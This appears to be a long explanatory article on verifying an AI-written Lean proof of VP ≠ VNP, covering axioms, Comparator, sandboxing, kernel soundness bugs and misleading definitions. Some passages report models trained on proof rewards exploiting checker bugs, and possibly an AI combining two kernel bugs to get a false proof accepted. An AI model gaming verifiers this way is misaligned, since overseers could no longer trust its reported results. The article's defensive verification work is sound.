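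It is unclear how far the new method reaches. 张 quotes Tom Gur of Cambridge, who told New Scientist that it goes far beyond earlier techniques but that its range still needs study. Fortnow doubts that it can handle ordinary computation and illustrates the difference with an example. One can test whether an algebraic circuit of moderate degree computes the zero polynomial by plugging in random numbers. A non-zero polynomial of degree 100 is 0 at no more than 1 percent of the points whose coordinates come from a fixed set of 10,000 field elements. The corresponding question for logic circuits, whether any input makes the output true, is NP-complete even for circuits with two layers of gates.

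### Constants and "large enough"

A paper can state that something holds "for some constant c and all large m" and reuse those words a dozen times with a different c each time. In Lean, each use needs its own constant and its own threshold, and the proof has to combine them. Suppose the rank case gives the bound with constant c₁ from m₁ on, and the diagonalization gives it with c₂ from m₂ on. The theorem then holds with the smaller constant, from the larger threshold on. The second half of that sentence looks like this in Lean (an illustration, as before):

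```lean
example (P Q : ℕ → Prop)
    (hP : ∃ a, ∀ m ≥ a, P m) (hQ : ∃ b, ∀ m ≥ b, Q m) :
    ∃ k, ∀ m ≥ k, P m ∧ Q m := by
  obtain ⟨a, ha⟩ := hP
  obtain ⟨b, hb⟩ := hQ
  exact ⟨max a b, fun m hm =>
    ⟨ha m (le_trans (le_max_left a b) hm),
     hb m (le_trans (le_max_right a b) hm)⟩⟩
```

If P holds from a on and Q holds from b on, both hold from max a b on. The last two lines only prove that a number at least as large as max a b is at least as large as both a and b. Mathlib can shorten this because it defines "eventually" precisely and has a lemma that combines two such statements, so the author doesn't have to name any thresholds.

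The code also doesn't have to compute c, because the statement only requires that some positive c exists. Lean accepts a proof of that even if nobody can extract a value from it. Small matrices aren't a problem either, unlike the short inputs in Lautemann's theorem. Claude's bound only covers large m, so the proof can ignore any finite number of exceptions.

Rounding takes more care. An argument might divide a matrix into (log m)^(1/3) blocks, but the number of blocks has to be a whole number. The formula gives exactly 3 for m = 2²⁷, but about 3.10 for m = one billion. Rounding down a number that is at least 1 removes at most half of it, so c worsens by at most a factor of 2, but the Lean code must include a proof of this and of every later inequality that uses the rounded number.

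Moving a bound from one polynomial to another also changes c. Suppose the n-th member of some family needs exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) gates and is a projection of the m × m permanent with m = n³. Since log n is a third of log m, the bound for the permanent is exp(c′·(log m)^(4/3)), where c′ is c divided by 3^(4/3), or about 23 percent of c. The exponent stays 4/3 under any polynomial increase in size.

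That covers only matrices whose size is a perfect cube. A proof on paper can handle other sizes in half a sentence, by padding the matrix to a cube size with ones in the new diagonal entries and zeros in the other new entries, which leaves its permanent unchanged.

### Old theorems the code may need

If the proof transfers its bound to the permanent in this way, it probably relies on Valiant's completeness theorem, and the Lean code then has to include the graph construction with its gadgets. The code would also need a separate construction for the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial in characteristic 2, and a proof of whatever version of Strassen's duality theorem the argument uses.

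A formalization can sometimes use a weaker result than the theorem a paper cites. The paper's oldest reference is to 1918 work by Hardy and Ramanujan, whose most famous paper of that year estimates the number of partitions of n, the ways to write n as a sum of positive whole numbers, ignoring order. Partitions also label the pieces into which Vrana and Zuiddam divide large powers of tensors, so a proof in this area may well need an upper bound on the number of partitions.

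If that is the purpose here, a much cruder estimate could be enough. A partition of n has fewer than √n parts larger than √n, and the remaining parts are determined by how often each number up to √n occurs. There are therefore at most (n + 1)^(2√n) partitions. For n = 100 this estimate has 41 digits, while the exact number is 190,569,292. But the estimate grows more slowly than any exponential function, and its proof is a short counting argument instead of the complex analysis that Hardy and Ramanujan used.

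The published accounts confirm little of this in detail. Faisal reports that the Lean code verifies the internal steps of the proof, so it must handle the constants, thresholds and background results somewhere, unless it assumes some of them as axioms. Finding out whether it gives a value for c, and which older theorems it proves, would require reading the files.

### The full bound or only the separation

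Reporters have also not said whether the final Lean theorem includes the full bound, with its exponent (log m)^(1/3), or only states that VP ≠ VNP. Nor have they said whether it covers the extension to approximating circuits. The full bound should be easy to recognize in Statement.lean because, unlike the bare separation, it needs a logarithm and a fractional power.

There is a recent precedent for a Lean theorem that is weaker than the one in its paper. OpenAI's paper against the Exponential Time Hypothesis gives an algorithm whose running time, for n variables, is essentially 2^(O(n·log log n/√(log n))). According to Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), the Lean version proves a slightly weaker bound. Either bound refutes the hypothesis, because both are below 2^(cn) for every fixed c > 0 once n is large. Aaronson predicted that people would seize on small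 deviations between the Lean code and the text of the VP ≠ VNP papers to declare the proofs wrong.

A weaker bound would also be enough to prove VP ≠ VNP here. If the exponent in the Lean theorem were (log m)^(1/4), as in OpenAI's bound, then with c = 1 and base-2 logarithms the bound would pass m³ at m = 2⁸¹ instead of 2²⁷. Even an exponent of log log m would be enough, because it too grows without limit.

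## How the code is checked

Anyone who downloads the repository can have a computer check whether the files prove the bound stated in the final Lean theorem. Compiling the code is not enough, because a project can compile without errors even if Lean's kernel never checked its main theorem.

### Compilation

The command `lake build` compiles a Lean project. Lake, Lean's build tool, fetches the libraries the project lists and compiles each file after the ones it imports. In each file, Lean's elaborator interprets the code, runs its tactics and produces a proof term for each theorem. The kernel checks each term, and Lean saves the result in a compiled `.olean` file.

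Lake normally compiles only the files that the project's root file imports, directly or indirectly. If those imports left out the file with the main theorem, `lake build` would still finish without errors. *Did you prove it?*, the Lean community's guidelines for people who announce a Lean proof, therefore requires the build to include that file.

Compiling someone else's Lean code is also a security risk. Tactics are programs that run during compilation, and any file can define new ones. *A better Lean checker* (Rute, 2025) proposed an official tool for checking untrusted proofs, and Niels Voss replied that a tactic could install a virus that makes Lean accept certain proofs. According to Xena, Buzzard put Anthropic's Fermat code in a sandbox, an environment that keeps a program away from the rest of the computer, before trying to compile it. The computer ran out of memory, and Anthropic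 provided access to one with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. The VP ≠ VNP code has less than 1 percent as many lines, and Mathlib's files can be downloaded already compiled, so an ordinary computer can probably build it.

A build can include every file and still accept a theorem that the kernel never checked. One of Sonny's seven test files uses a trick that skips the kernel, and `lake build` reports success. Catching it requires a replay, in which a separate program such as leanchecker reads the compiled files and runs every definition and theorem through the kernel again.

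Such gaps can also appear without any intent to deceive. Rute describes a bug found through proofs by a DeepSeek model. The common tactic `apply?` could keep a theorem from being added to Lean's records, and nothing in the file looked very suspicious. A model trained by trial and error, with a reward for every accepted proof, can find such a bug by chance and then use it repeatedly.

The checkmarks in Lean's editor are even weaker evidence. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows Lean 4.33.1 marking a nonsensical few-line proof as correct. The bug was in a low-level function that cuts pieces out of strings, not in the kernel, and it affected every stable version of Lean up to and including 4.33.1.

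### Missing proofs and axioms

Searching the files for the word "sorry" is a poor way to find missing proofs. The word can occur in a comment, and a challenge file contains it by design. Lean offers a better method, because it treats every `sorry` as a use of a special axiom called sorryAx, and it can list the axioms behind any theorem:

```lean
theorem six_isDouble : IsDouble 6 := sorry
#print axioms six_isDouble
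```

For this toy theorem, Lean prints sorryAx. With the real proof, ⟨3, rfl⟩, it reports that the theorem depends on no axioms. The command also covers every lemma that the proof uses, directly or indirectly. If the main theorem relied on an unproved lemma anywhere in the 73,000 lines, sorryAx would appear in the theorem's list of axioms.

The same list would show whether the project had assumed a background result, such as a version of Strassen's duality theorem, instead of proving it. The Lean community's guidelines allow only three names in the list: propext, Classical.choice and Quot.sound. Lean declares them roughly as follows.

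```lean
axiom propext {a b : Prop} : (a ↔ b) → a = b
axiom Classical.choice {α : Sort u} : Nonempty α → α
axiom Quot.sound {α : Sort u} {r : α → α → Prop} {a b : α} :
    r a b → Quot.mk r a = Quot.mk r b
```

**propext** makes two propositions equal if each implies the other. For a field K, "2 ≠ 0 in K" and "K does not have characteristic 2" are equivalent, so either can replace the other anywhere in a proof.

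**Classical.choice** turns a proof that a type has at least one element into an unspecified element of that type. For example, if a family is in VP, there is a small circuit for each n, and this axiom gives a function that picks one for every n. Together with the other two axioms, it implies that every proposition is either true or false. Proofs that split into two cases without establishing which one holds depend on this.

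The axiom **Quot.sound** makes related elements equal in a quotient type. For example, to build the integers modulo 3, we relate integers whose difference is a multiple of 3, and the axiom then makes 1 and 4 equal in the quotient. Lean also uses it to prove that two functions are equal if they agree on every input. Mathlib uses this result to show that two polynomials with the same coefficients are equal.

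Mathematicians use all three principles routinely, and logicians have worked out how strong they are. Work by Werner and Carneiro showed that Lean is consistent exactly when ordinary set theory remains consistent after adding infinitely many inaccessible cardinals, which are infinite sizes too large for the usual axioms to prove that they exist. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Lorenzo Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) sharpens this result by showing that Lean can prove a statement about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers exactly when the extended set theory can. VP ≠ VNP over all countable fields is such a statement, since sets of natural numbers can encode a countable field and a family of circuits.

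Faisal's account of the release does not list the axioms Claude's theorem uses. If the theorem includes the full bound, it almost certainly uses all three standard axioms, because Mathlib's real numbers and logarithms depend on them. Anthropic reported only these three for the Fermat proof. In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) found the same for that proof's five main theorems. Lean's core files declare 15 axioms, but only the ones a theorem uses matter.

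The list of axioms also depends on the version of Lean. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* gives the example of a one-line theorem about even numbers. Lean 4.35.0 lists propext and Quot.sound for it, and Lean 4.36.0 adds Classical.choice, although nobody changed the file. The newer version uses a different proof of a small library fact. Such a change is harmless as long as the added axiom is one of the standard three.

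### Comparator

A theorem can pass all these checks and still be misleading. Rute shows how to "prove" 1 + 0 = 0 in two lines. The first line redefines + on the natural numbers as multiplication, and the second proves the equation, which now means 1 · 0 = 0. The build and replay succeed, the axiom list is clean, and Lean displays the theorem as 1 + 0 = 0. A similar line hidden in one of the project's files could change the meaning of a symbol in Claude's theorem.

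Rute therefore proposed comparing each proof with a separately written reference statement. Two volunteers had already built such tools, but Rute wanted one that Lean's developers would maintain. The Lean FRO, which develops Lean, later wrote Comparator to judge AI-written proofs in the AIMO mathematics competitions.

Lean's *Comparator* documentation describes a small configuration file that tells the tool what to compare. For the toy theorem it could look like this:

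```json
{
  "challenge_module": "Challenge",
  "solution_module": "Solution",
  "theorem_names": ["six_isDouble"],
  "permitted_axioms": ["propext", "Classical.choice", "Quot.sound"],
  "enable_nanoda": true
}
```

The challenge is the reference file, and the solution states the same theorem and proves it. Comparator goes through these steps:

1. It compiles the challenge in a sandbox.
2. A program called lean4export writes the compiled result in a format that other tools can read. This step also runs in a sandbox.
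3. Comparator compiles and exports the solution in the same way.
4. It checks that the theorem's statement, and every definition the statement relies on, is the same in both exports.
5. It checks that the solution's proof uses only the permitted axioms.
6. It sends the exported solution through the Lean kernel.

The sandbox program, landrun, lets the compilation read any file on the computer but write only to the project's .lake folder and the system's device folder. Comparator also avoids opening the compiled .olean files itself, because Lean loads them straight into memory and someone could use a deliberately corrupted file to attack the program that reads it.

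Step 4 stops the trick with 1 + 0 = 0. In the challenge, + means ordinary addition, and in the solution it means multiplication, so the two statements differ even though they look the same. For the permanent bound, the comparison would cover the four definitions its statement uses and everything they depend on, down to Lean's basic types. The solution can add any number of lemmas and definitions for the proof, because they don't affect the statement.

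If Comparator succeeds, it guarantees that the solution proves the same statement as the challenge, uses no axioms beyond the permitted ones, and passes the Lean kernel. These guarantees depend on several assumptions:

- The user trusts the challenge file, everything it imports and the lakefile.
- The user has not compiled the solution, or any other untrusted file, on the same system before.
- landrun and lean4export are installed where Comparator can find them.
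- landrun works, and the solution cannot break out of the sandbox.
- The Lean kernel is correct or, if nanoda also runs, at least one of the two kernels is.
- The user does not run the tool from an account with special privileges.

Two of these assumptions need care with Anthropic's repository. Challenge.lean and the lakefile come from the same company as the proof, so a user should read both first (whether the theorem statement in Challenge.lean is the right one is a separate question). Running `lake build` on the whole repository is a natural first step, but it violates the assumption about earlier compilation, and a program hidden in the solution could use that build to alter the challenge file. Someone who wants Comparator's guarantees should therefore start with a fresh copy on a clean machine.

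The configuration file is also worth checking because it lists, under `definition_names`, any definitions that the challenge leaves open for the solution to fill in. Comparator checks the type and axioms of these definitions but not their content. Lean's documentation gives the example of a challenge that asks whether the Riemann hypothesis is true by leaving open a proposition that must be equivalent to it. The solution can fill in the Riemann hypothesis itself, which makes the proof trivial. If a challenge for VP ≠ VNP left the definition of circuit size open, a solution could define it so that every circuit counts as enormous.

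### nanoda and the Collatz bug

By itself, Comparator depends on a single kernel. The main alternative to Lean's kernel is nanoda, which Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. It rechecks every step of the exported proof with its own code, so a bug in Lean's kernel does not carry over to it. When both run, a false proof has to pass two programs written by different people.

On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with the help of AI. The conjecture states that repeatedly halving a positive whole number if it is even, and otherwise multiplying it by 3 and adding 1, always leads to 1. Kumar's code contained no `sorry`, and both the Lean kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

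Leonardo de Moura traces the error to the kernel's treatment of nested types in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*. A nested type contains itself inside another type, as in this illustration:

```lean
structure Tagged (α : Type) (tag : Nat) where
  value : α

inductive Chain where
  | stop : Chain
  | next : Tagged Chain 7 → Chain
```

A chain is either a stop or a link. A link holds another chain, wrapped in a `Tagged` structure with the number 7 as its tag. The structure stores a value but never uses the tag. To check the type `Chain`, the kernel replaces `Tagged Chain 7` with an auxiliary type that holds a chain but omits the 7.

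The kernel checked the auxiliary type but never the part that had disappeared. Someone could therefore replace the 7 with an expression containing a type error, and the kernel would accept it. They could then use this to prove False. Since False implies everything, the same bug could have produced proofs of both VP ≠ VNP and VP = VNP. Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-72844*, an entry in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, notes that the proof of False uses no axioms, so the axiom list would not have revealed it.

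An ordinary Lean file could not trigger the bug, because the elaborator catches the type error before it reaches the kernel. Kumar's code used metaprogramming to build the type and send it directly to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming. De Moura disagreed, arguing that an attacker could also write compiled files directly or change the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad input wherever it comes from.

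The Collatz bug was in the proof data itself and could be exploited even with Comparator, as Lean (2026) warned in the release note for version 4.32.2. A week earlier, Lean's developers had fixed another kernel bug, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the release note for that fix (Lean, 2026), the older bug required a malicious program to run in the same process as the kernel. Comparator was safe from it because Comparator runs the solution's programs separately.

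nanoda did not share the bug. It checked the spot that Lean's kernel skipped, but it had an unrelated bug of its own, in expressions that take one component out of a structure. It did not verify the name of the structure's type. Because Lean's kernel ignored whatever stood in the skipped spot, Kumar's proof could put an expression there that was made to fool nanoda.

Jeremy Chen had reported the nanoda bug, and it was fixed a week before anyone reported the one in Lean. A current copy of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the model had seen the nanoda report. If it had, the protection from two kernels is weaker than it seems. Two unrelated bugs are very unlikely to let the same false proof through by accident, but someone who knows both bugs can build a proof that uses them together.

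In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), Lawrence Paulson, one of the original developers of the proof assistant Isabelle, doubted that it was worth storing proofs, as Lean does, so that another program can check them later. He knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had let through. Isabelle doesn't need to store full proofs, which saves a lot of memory, because its programming language prevents other code from creating a theorem except through the kernel's rules.

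De Moura's postmortem, published two days after Paulson's essay, contains evidence for the other side. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had searched the Lean kernel with an AI specialized in cybersecurity and found several more bugs. nanoda caught all of them, which shows that a second kernel can reject false proofs that Lean's kernel accepts. None of the bugs came from a theorem that anyone had announced, so Paulson's remark about past cases may stand. Another kernel, lean4lean, follows Lean's own code closely in this area and had the same Collatz bug, so a second kernel helps most when its author has worked independently.

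### The repair and the newer kernels

Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's code to a short proof of False and reported it on 28 July. Lean's developers posted a fix an hour later and released version 4.32.2 the same day. The kernel now checks the parts that used to disappear. A further change makes the kernel check that the parameters of a nested type behave as parameters. According to Lutra Security, the bug affected all versions before 4.32.2 and the test version 4.33.0-rc1.

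Anthropic released the VP ≠ VNP code almost four months later, so it had no reason to use a version of Lean with this bug. The repository's lean-toolchain file lists the version used. Anyone can still export a proof written for an older version and check it with current kernels.

Since October, Lean has made this easier. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a new command, `lake check`, which exports a project and rechecks it in a sandbox. With the option `--paranoid`, it also runs four other kernels, including nanoda and lean4lean.

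Another of the four, con-leche, comes with a proof that it is consistent. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under the close supervision of Joachim Breitner at the Lean FRO. The proof shows that whenever con-leche accepts a collection of definitions and theorems, some interpretation in set theory makes all of them true. Since no interpretation makes False true, con-leche cannot accept a proof of False, provided that the set theory is consistent and the program runs as written. The official Lean kernel checked this proof, so con-leche does not remove all reliance on that kernel.

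Because con-leche is written in Lean, a bug in Lean's compiler or in its arithmetic for large numbers could still keep it from running as written and make it give a wrong answer. Breitner therefore used AI to translate it into Rust and proved that the translation, con-ron, follows the same checking method. The Lean and Rust compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

### Anthropic's workflow and outside rebuilds

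Anthropic's repository has an automated workflow. Faisal says a second checker verifies the proof again in continuous integration, a system that reruns a project's checks when its files change, but doesn't name the checker. The file Challenge.lean suggests that it is Comparator. nanoda would be an obvious addition, since Comparator can run it with one extra setting.

Comparator compares the theorem's statement with a reference file, but without nanoda it still sends the proof through the same kernel that compiled it, so the proof steps get no independent check. Running nanoda alone provides that check but not the comparison. According to Lean's release notes, some of the kernel bugs fixed in summer 2026 could get past Comparator unless an external checker also ran. The workflow's configuration should show which programs Anthropic runs and in which versions.

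Anthropic set up the workflow, so it doesn't replace a rebuild by someone outside the company. Faisal's article, published the day after the release, mentions no such rebuild. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that Anthropic's Fermat proof had an outside rebuild from the start, in which Buzzard compiled the code and ran the standard checking tool on it.

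Andrew Sutherland of MIT checked the Riemann hypothesis proof even more thoroughly. Working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, he rebuilt it the day it was announced and published the results.

| Sutherland's check | Result by the evening of 20 November |
|---|---|
| Compilation of all 175,187 modules | No errors |
| Axioms of the five main theorems | Only the three standard ones |
| Mathlib's compiled files | Identical to the official copies, byte for byte |
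| Replay of every module through Lean's kernel | No rejections |
| nanoda on the full exported proof | Accepted after 27 minutes and 42 seconds |
| con-leche on the full exported proof | Accepted, and the statements match the challenge |
| Comparator | Still running |

Comparing the Mathlib files guards against an unnoticed change to the library. If someone altered the definition of a polynomial in a local copy of Mathlib, the challenge and the solution would both use the altered definition, and Comparator would find no difference between them.

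The same checks would take far less computing for the VP ≠ VNP proof, which has 324 Lean files. De Moura reports that con-leche checks all of Mathlib, about 2.5 million lines, in roughly 100 seconds on eight threads. Claude's code is about 3 percent as long. If its lines take about as much work to check as Mathlib's, con-leche could check the proof and all of Mathlib in less than two minutes. Compiling the files first would take longer, because Lean has to run every tactic again.

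## What the checking establishes

The claim that Claude proved VP ≠ VNP in Lean holds only if the code proves the formal statement and the formal statement means VP ≠ VNP. Kernels and Comparator can test the first condition, but somebody has to read the statement to judge the second.

Anthropic drew the same distinction in its README. According to Faisal, the company disclosed at the release on 23 November 2026 that no human mathematician had checked the proof. It also warned that no machine checks whether the formal statement matches the paper, and that only AI readers had judged this. Press accounts from the following days don't name anyone who has since compared Statement.lean with the paper.

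A news item by miho on the Czech site Root.cz, *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP*, reports that Anthropic's proof passed an external machine check with three independently implemented verifiers.

### Buzzard's four questions

In a November post on Xena, Buzzard lists four questions to ask about a Lean repository, particularly an AI-generated one, before calling its theorem correct. Does the Lean statement match the statement in words? Does the code compile? Does it prove the theorem as stated? Does it exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?

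Claude's code compiles. Independent verifiers work on an exported copy of the finished proof, and nobody can export a proof without compiling it first.

The code proves the theorem as stated only if it has no missing proofs, extra axioms or tricks that change a symbol's meaning between the reference file and the proof. Comparator tests for all three, and Anthropic's repository has the challenge file it needs. Querying the theorem itself in Lean shows which axioms it uses, while checking the whole project can list others. When Artificial Wasteland ran Lean's `lake check` on a project whose only theorem uses no axioms, the command still listed all three standard ones, because it also counts the axioms in Lean's own basic files. The project-wide list can still rule out missing proofs, because sorryAx would appear on it if anything in the exported code had one.

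The proof is very unlikely to exploit a kernel bug, because three separate verifiers have accepted it and a false step would have to get past all of them. Its length also makes an exploit less plausible. Anyone who could use a kernel bug to prove False could prove the theorem in one more step, and would need 73,000 lines of algebra only to hide the exploit. The sample Comparator configuration on Reservoir, Lean's package index, has nanoda switched off, so anyone who reruns the check with it unchanged will use only the official kernel.

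No kernel can check whether the Lean statement matches the statement in words. That depends on definitions that Claude wrote.

### How much there is to read

Buzzard says that a human Lean expert can typically compare the two statements easily, but he gives two examples where it is hard. The first comes from Formal Conjectures, DeepMind's collection of open problems written in Lean. A contributor proposed a statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in algebraic geometry. The statement relies on more than 10,000 lines of code on top of Mathlib, because Mathlib lacks some of the objects the conjecture is about.

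The other example is the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of this theorem. The file with the statement imports more than 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of the sporadic groups, which fit into no infinite family. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

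VP ≠ VNP needs far less. The illustrative Lean code in the earlier sections for circuits, VP, VNP, the permanent and the two theorems is under 40 lines. It omits the polynomial a circuit computes, the numbering of the matrix entries, and the Hamiltonian cycle polynomial with its bound, which together might take another 25 lines. Adding approximating circuits and using a more cautious style could bring the total to 200.

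| Theorem | Lean code to read beyond Mathlib |
|---|---|
| Riemann hypothesis | None, because Mathlib already has the statement |
| VP ≠ VNP | Roughly 60 to 200 lines (estimate) |
| Classification of finite simple groups | About 5,600 lines |
| Hodge conjecture | More than 10,000 lines |

Even 200 lines would be less than 0.3 percent of Claude's code. A complexity theorist who knows Lean could probably read them alongside the textbook definitions in an afternoon. Fortnow's post on the Computational Complexity blog defines algebraic circuits, VP and VNP in four sentences.

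The theorem's fame also makes its Lean statement easier to check. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, started a discussion among Lean users about how to judge such proofs. In that discussion, Timothy Chow thought it much harder to check a Lean version of some lemma from a preprint than a Lean proof of a well-known conjecture. An average referee can't easily tell whether the code and the preprint state the same lemma. Many people know how VP ≠ VNP should be stated, so they can judge the Lean statement without opening Claude's paper.

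Rute also wanted people to write challenge files for open problems, so that the statement to be proved is fixed before anyone claims a proof. For VP ≠ VNP, Claude instead wrote the Lean statement along with the proof.

For the classification of finite simple groups, Buzzard considers the proof by far the best evidence that the theorem is stated correctly. The theorem is that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If the code defined the largest sporadic group incorrectly, the real group would be missing from the list, so the theorem as stated would be false and could not have a valid proof.

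This argument is much weaker for a lower bound. If a definition makes circuits too weak, as measuring them by tree size does, the bound remains true, so the existence of a proof is no evidence against that kind of error.

### When the code proves something else

In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, and Buzzard looked at the 290 theorems that came with Lean code. For about 38 of them, or 13 percent, the code does not include a statement of the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. Buzzard's impression is that the company published before some of the formalizations were complete.

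One of these papers proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 1960. The main theorem in its Lean code is the paper's Corollary 5.4. Buzzard calls that an impressive achievement, but a reader who saw only that the code compiles could easily think Lean had checked the whole conjecture.

The gap is smaller for OpenAI's Lean proof against the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which establishes the slightly weaker bound already mentioned. Novaknown gives that bound as 2^(O(n·(log log n)²/√(log n))), which has one more factor of log log n in the exponent than the paper's bound. If we ignore the constants hidden in the O, then at log log n = 20, where n has more than 300,000 digits, the paper's bound is about 2^(0.02n) and the Lean bound is about 2^(0.39n). Both coefficients shrink toward 0 as n grows further.

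Both companies' Lean proofs against this hypothesis had another gap. They measured running time on a theoretical machine model, while the papers used a model closer to an ordinary computer. Carlos Toledo, an independent replicator, pointed out on the day of the release that the step between the two models was informal. Eleven days later, Toledo reported Lean checks that closed the gap for both proofs, though Claude agents had written the new code and some connecting steps remained in prose. Another volunteer, Totó Busnello, read both formal statements but did not compare them with the papers.

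Claude's VP ≠ VNP proof can't have this gap, because the theorem is about the number of gates and involves no machines or running times. But the case shows how quickly outsiders can find a mismatch when the formal statement is short enough to read.

Sometimes the code covers less than the papers but still settles the main question. OpenAI's papers of 4 December 2026 disprove the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, which says that any space with the topology of a four-dimensional sphere also has the standard sphere's smooth structure. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that the papers prove there are infinitely many counterexamples but Lean checked only one, which is enough to disprove the conjecture.

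AI readers can find mismatches too. Artificial Wasteland is a website written by instances of a model, and 26 Lean files back up its claims about theorems. Six kernels accepted all 26 files. AI agents then compared every claim on the site with the corresponding Lean statement and its definitions. They found thirteen claims that went further than the files, all of which were corrected, and listed twenty more problems for later. Most of those twenty arose because the Lean theorem was about the file's own definition, and the web page applied the result to the real thing the definition was supposed to represent.

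The AI readings that Anthropic reports for VP ≠ VNP are some evidence. They would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had published what the readers compared and found. It would also help if some of the readers had been models from another developer, because a model that misunderstands a definition while writing it may well misunderstand it the same way while reading it.

### Misleading definitions that pass every check

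Sonny's three test files with misleading definitions or types show how little it takes to pass every automatic check. One of them proves 2 + 2 = 5 in a number system that has only one number. The trick fits on a single line (this version is an illustration):

```lean
example : (2 + 2 : Fin 1) = 5 := by decide
```

Fin 1 is the type of natural numbers below 1, so 0 is its only element. The symbols 2 and 5 both stand for 0 there, so the equation is true. Another file redefines + so that every sum is 1 too large. The third defines a prime as a number whose only divisors are 1 and itself, without requiring it to be at least 2, so 1 counts as prime.

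The one-number trick could not produce a false proof of VP ≠ VNP. Mathlib requires 0 ≠ 1 in every field, which rules out the one-number system. Even if a project wrote its own definition of a field and forgot this condition, the theorem would also have to hold for that system. All polynomials over it are equal, so VP would equal VNP there and the theorem would be false.

A wrong plus sign is more dangerous. Suppose someone typed × instead of + for addition gates in the definition of what a circuit computes. Every circuit would then compute a constant times a product of variables. No circuit would compute the 2 × 2 permanent ad + bc, or any larger one, so any lower bound on the number of gates in a circuit for these permanents would be true simply because no such circuit exists. The kernel would accept a short proof of the bound, and Comparator would not catch the error because the challenge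 and the solution would contain the same wrong definition.

Trying to prove that VP ≠ VNP would expose this mistake. If g is a constant times a product of variables, then summing g over all 0-1 values of the extra variables gives another polynomial of the same form. VNP would then equal VP, and the theorem would be false. A Lean file that proves both the permanent bound and the separation is therefore safer than one that proves only the bound, as long as both results use the same definition of a circuit.

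These examples are artificial, but a recently announced proof of P = NP had a real mismatch. *GCY's audit of the claimed degree-4 P = NP proof (UACD)* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) found nothing wrong with the Lean proofs in Ziad Ramadan's repository, but the theorems they prove do not imply P = NP. All 25 modules compiled and passed a kernel replay, and none of the 2,757 declarations that the audit examined used a missing proof or a non-standard axiom.

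Ramadan's method derives consequences from a logic problem using polynomials of degree at most 4. It would be a fast algorithm for every problem only if that limit were always enough. The Lean code guarantees an answer only if the limit can grow with the problem, which also increases the running time. In the audit, the solver stopped at "UNDECIDED" on small puzzles with 16 variables and no solution. The code is correct, but a careful reading of the theorem shows that it does not state P = NP.

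### Aaronson's reply to doubters

Aaronson holds that a Lean proof certifies correctness well beyond what mathematicians normally demand of a journal paper. This is plainly right for the steps of a proof. A referee reads a long argument once, skips what looks routine and can miss errors. László Babai's fast algorithm for deciding whether two networks have the same structure stood for 14 months before Harald Helfgott found a serious error in the analysis, which Babai then repaired. OpenAI has retracted three of its 722 papers because of a sign error, the kind of mistake that Lean's kernel catches. None of the three came with Lean code.

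The comparison with journals works less well for the statement of the theorem. A referee usually finds the statement the easiest part of a paper to judge, because it uses the same language as the textbooks. Lean makes the steps of the proof nearly certain, but the statement has to be translated into Lean, and the translation could be wrong. An ordinary paper doesn't have this risk. Still, checking 60 to 200 lines of translation is much less work for human readers than checking a 70-page argument.

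Aaronson also objects to people who call a proof fallacious because its repository contains unused Lean code or because the code differs slightly from the paper. Unused code can't affect the theorem, since the kernel checks the finished proof and everything it relies on. A difference between the code and the paper matters only if the theorem in the code no longer implies the result people care about. OpenAI's weaker bound against the Exponential Time Hypothesis passes that test, but the Lean code for Lech's conjecture doesn't.

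The Lean theorem would still establish VP ≠ VNP if the code used a smaller exponent than the paper, and anything the paper proves beyond that theorem would have the same standing as any other preprint result. The theorem would not establish VP ≠ VNP if the code measured formula size instead of circuit size, though that difference might look just as small on the page.

Aaronson is willing to hear about real technical problems from experts. For now, the result has raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 percent.

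### OpenAI's proof as corroboration

The bound in OpenAI's separate proof has the exponent 5/4 where Claude's has 4/3. If the unknown constants were 1 and the logarithms base 2, then at n = 2⁴⁰⁹⁶ OpenAI's bound for the n × n permanent would be n⁸ and Claude's would be n¹⁶.

Claude's bound is larger than OpenAI's for all large n, so it implies OpenAI's, assuming that both use equivalent definitions and cover the same fields. OpenAI's bound does not imply Claude's, so OpenAI's proof supports the claim that the permanent has no polynomial-size circuits but gives no direct support for the exponent 4/3, which depends on Claude's proof alone.

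The agreement between the two proofs is stronger support the more independent they are. 新智元 describes them as taking different routes, while Aaronson's early impression was that the techniques look similar. 张's comparison falls somewhere in between. Claude's paper cites an OpenAI manuscript, so Claude had seen at least some of OpenAI's work.

The use of similar techniques in the two proofs does little to weaken the evidence that the theorem is true. The kernel checks each proof from beginning to end, so a false step in one could not have slipped into the other just because the ideas are related. The proofs in the two repositories are also quite different, which makes it even less likely that both depend on a kernel bug.

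The kernel doesn't check what definitions mean. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each development had a 5 percent chance of containing a definition error that made its theorem much easier than the real one. If these errors were independent, the chance that both developments contained one would be 0.25 percent. But if 1 of those 5 percentage points came from a cause that affects both developments at once, the chance would be about 1.2 percent, nearly five times as high. Even a modest shared cause can therefore account for most of the risk that both are wrong.

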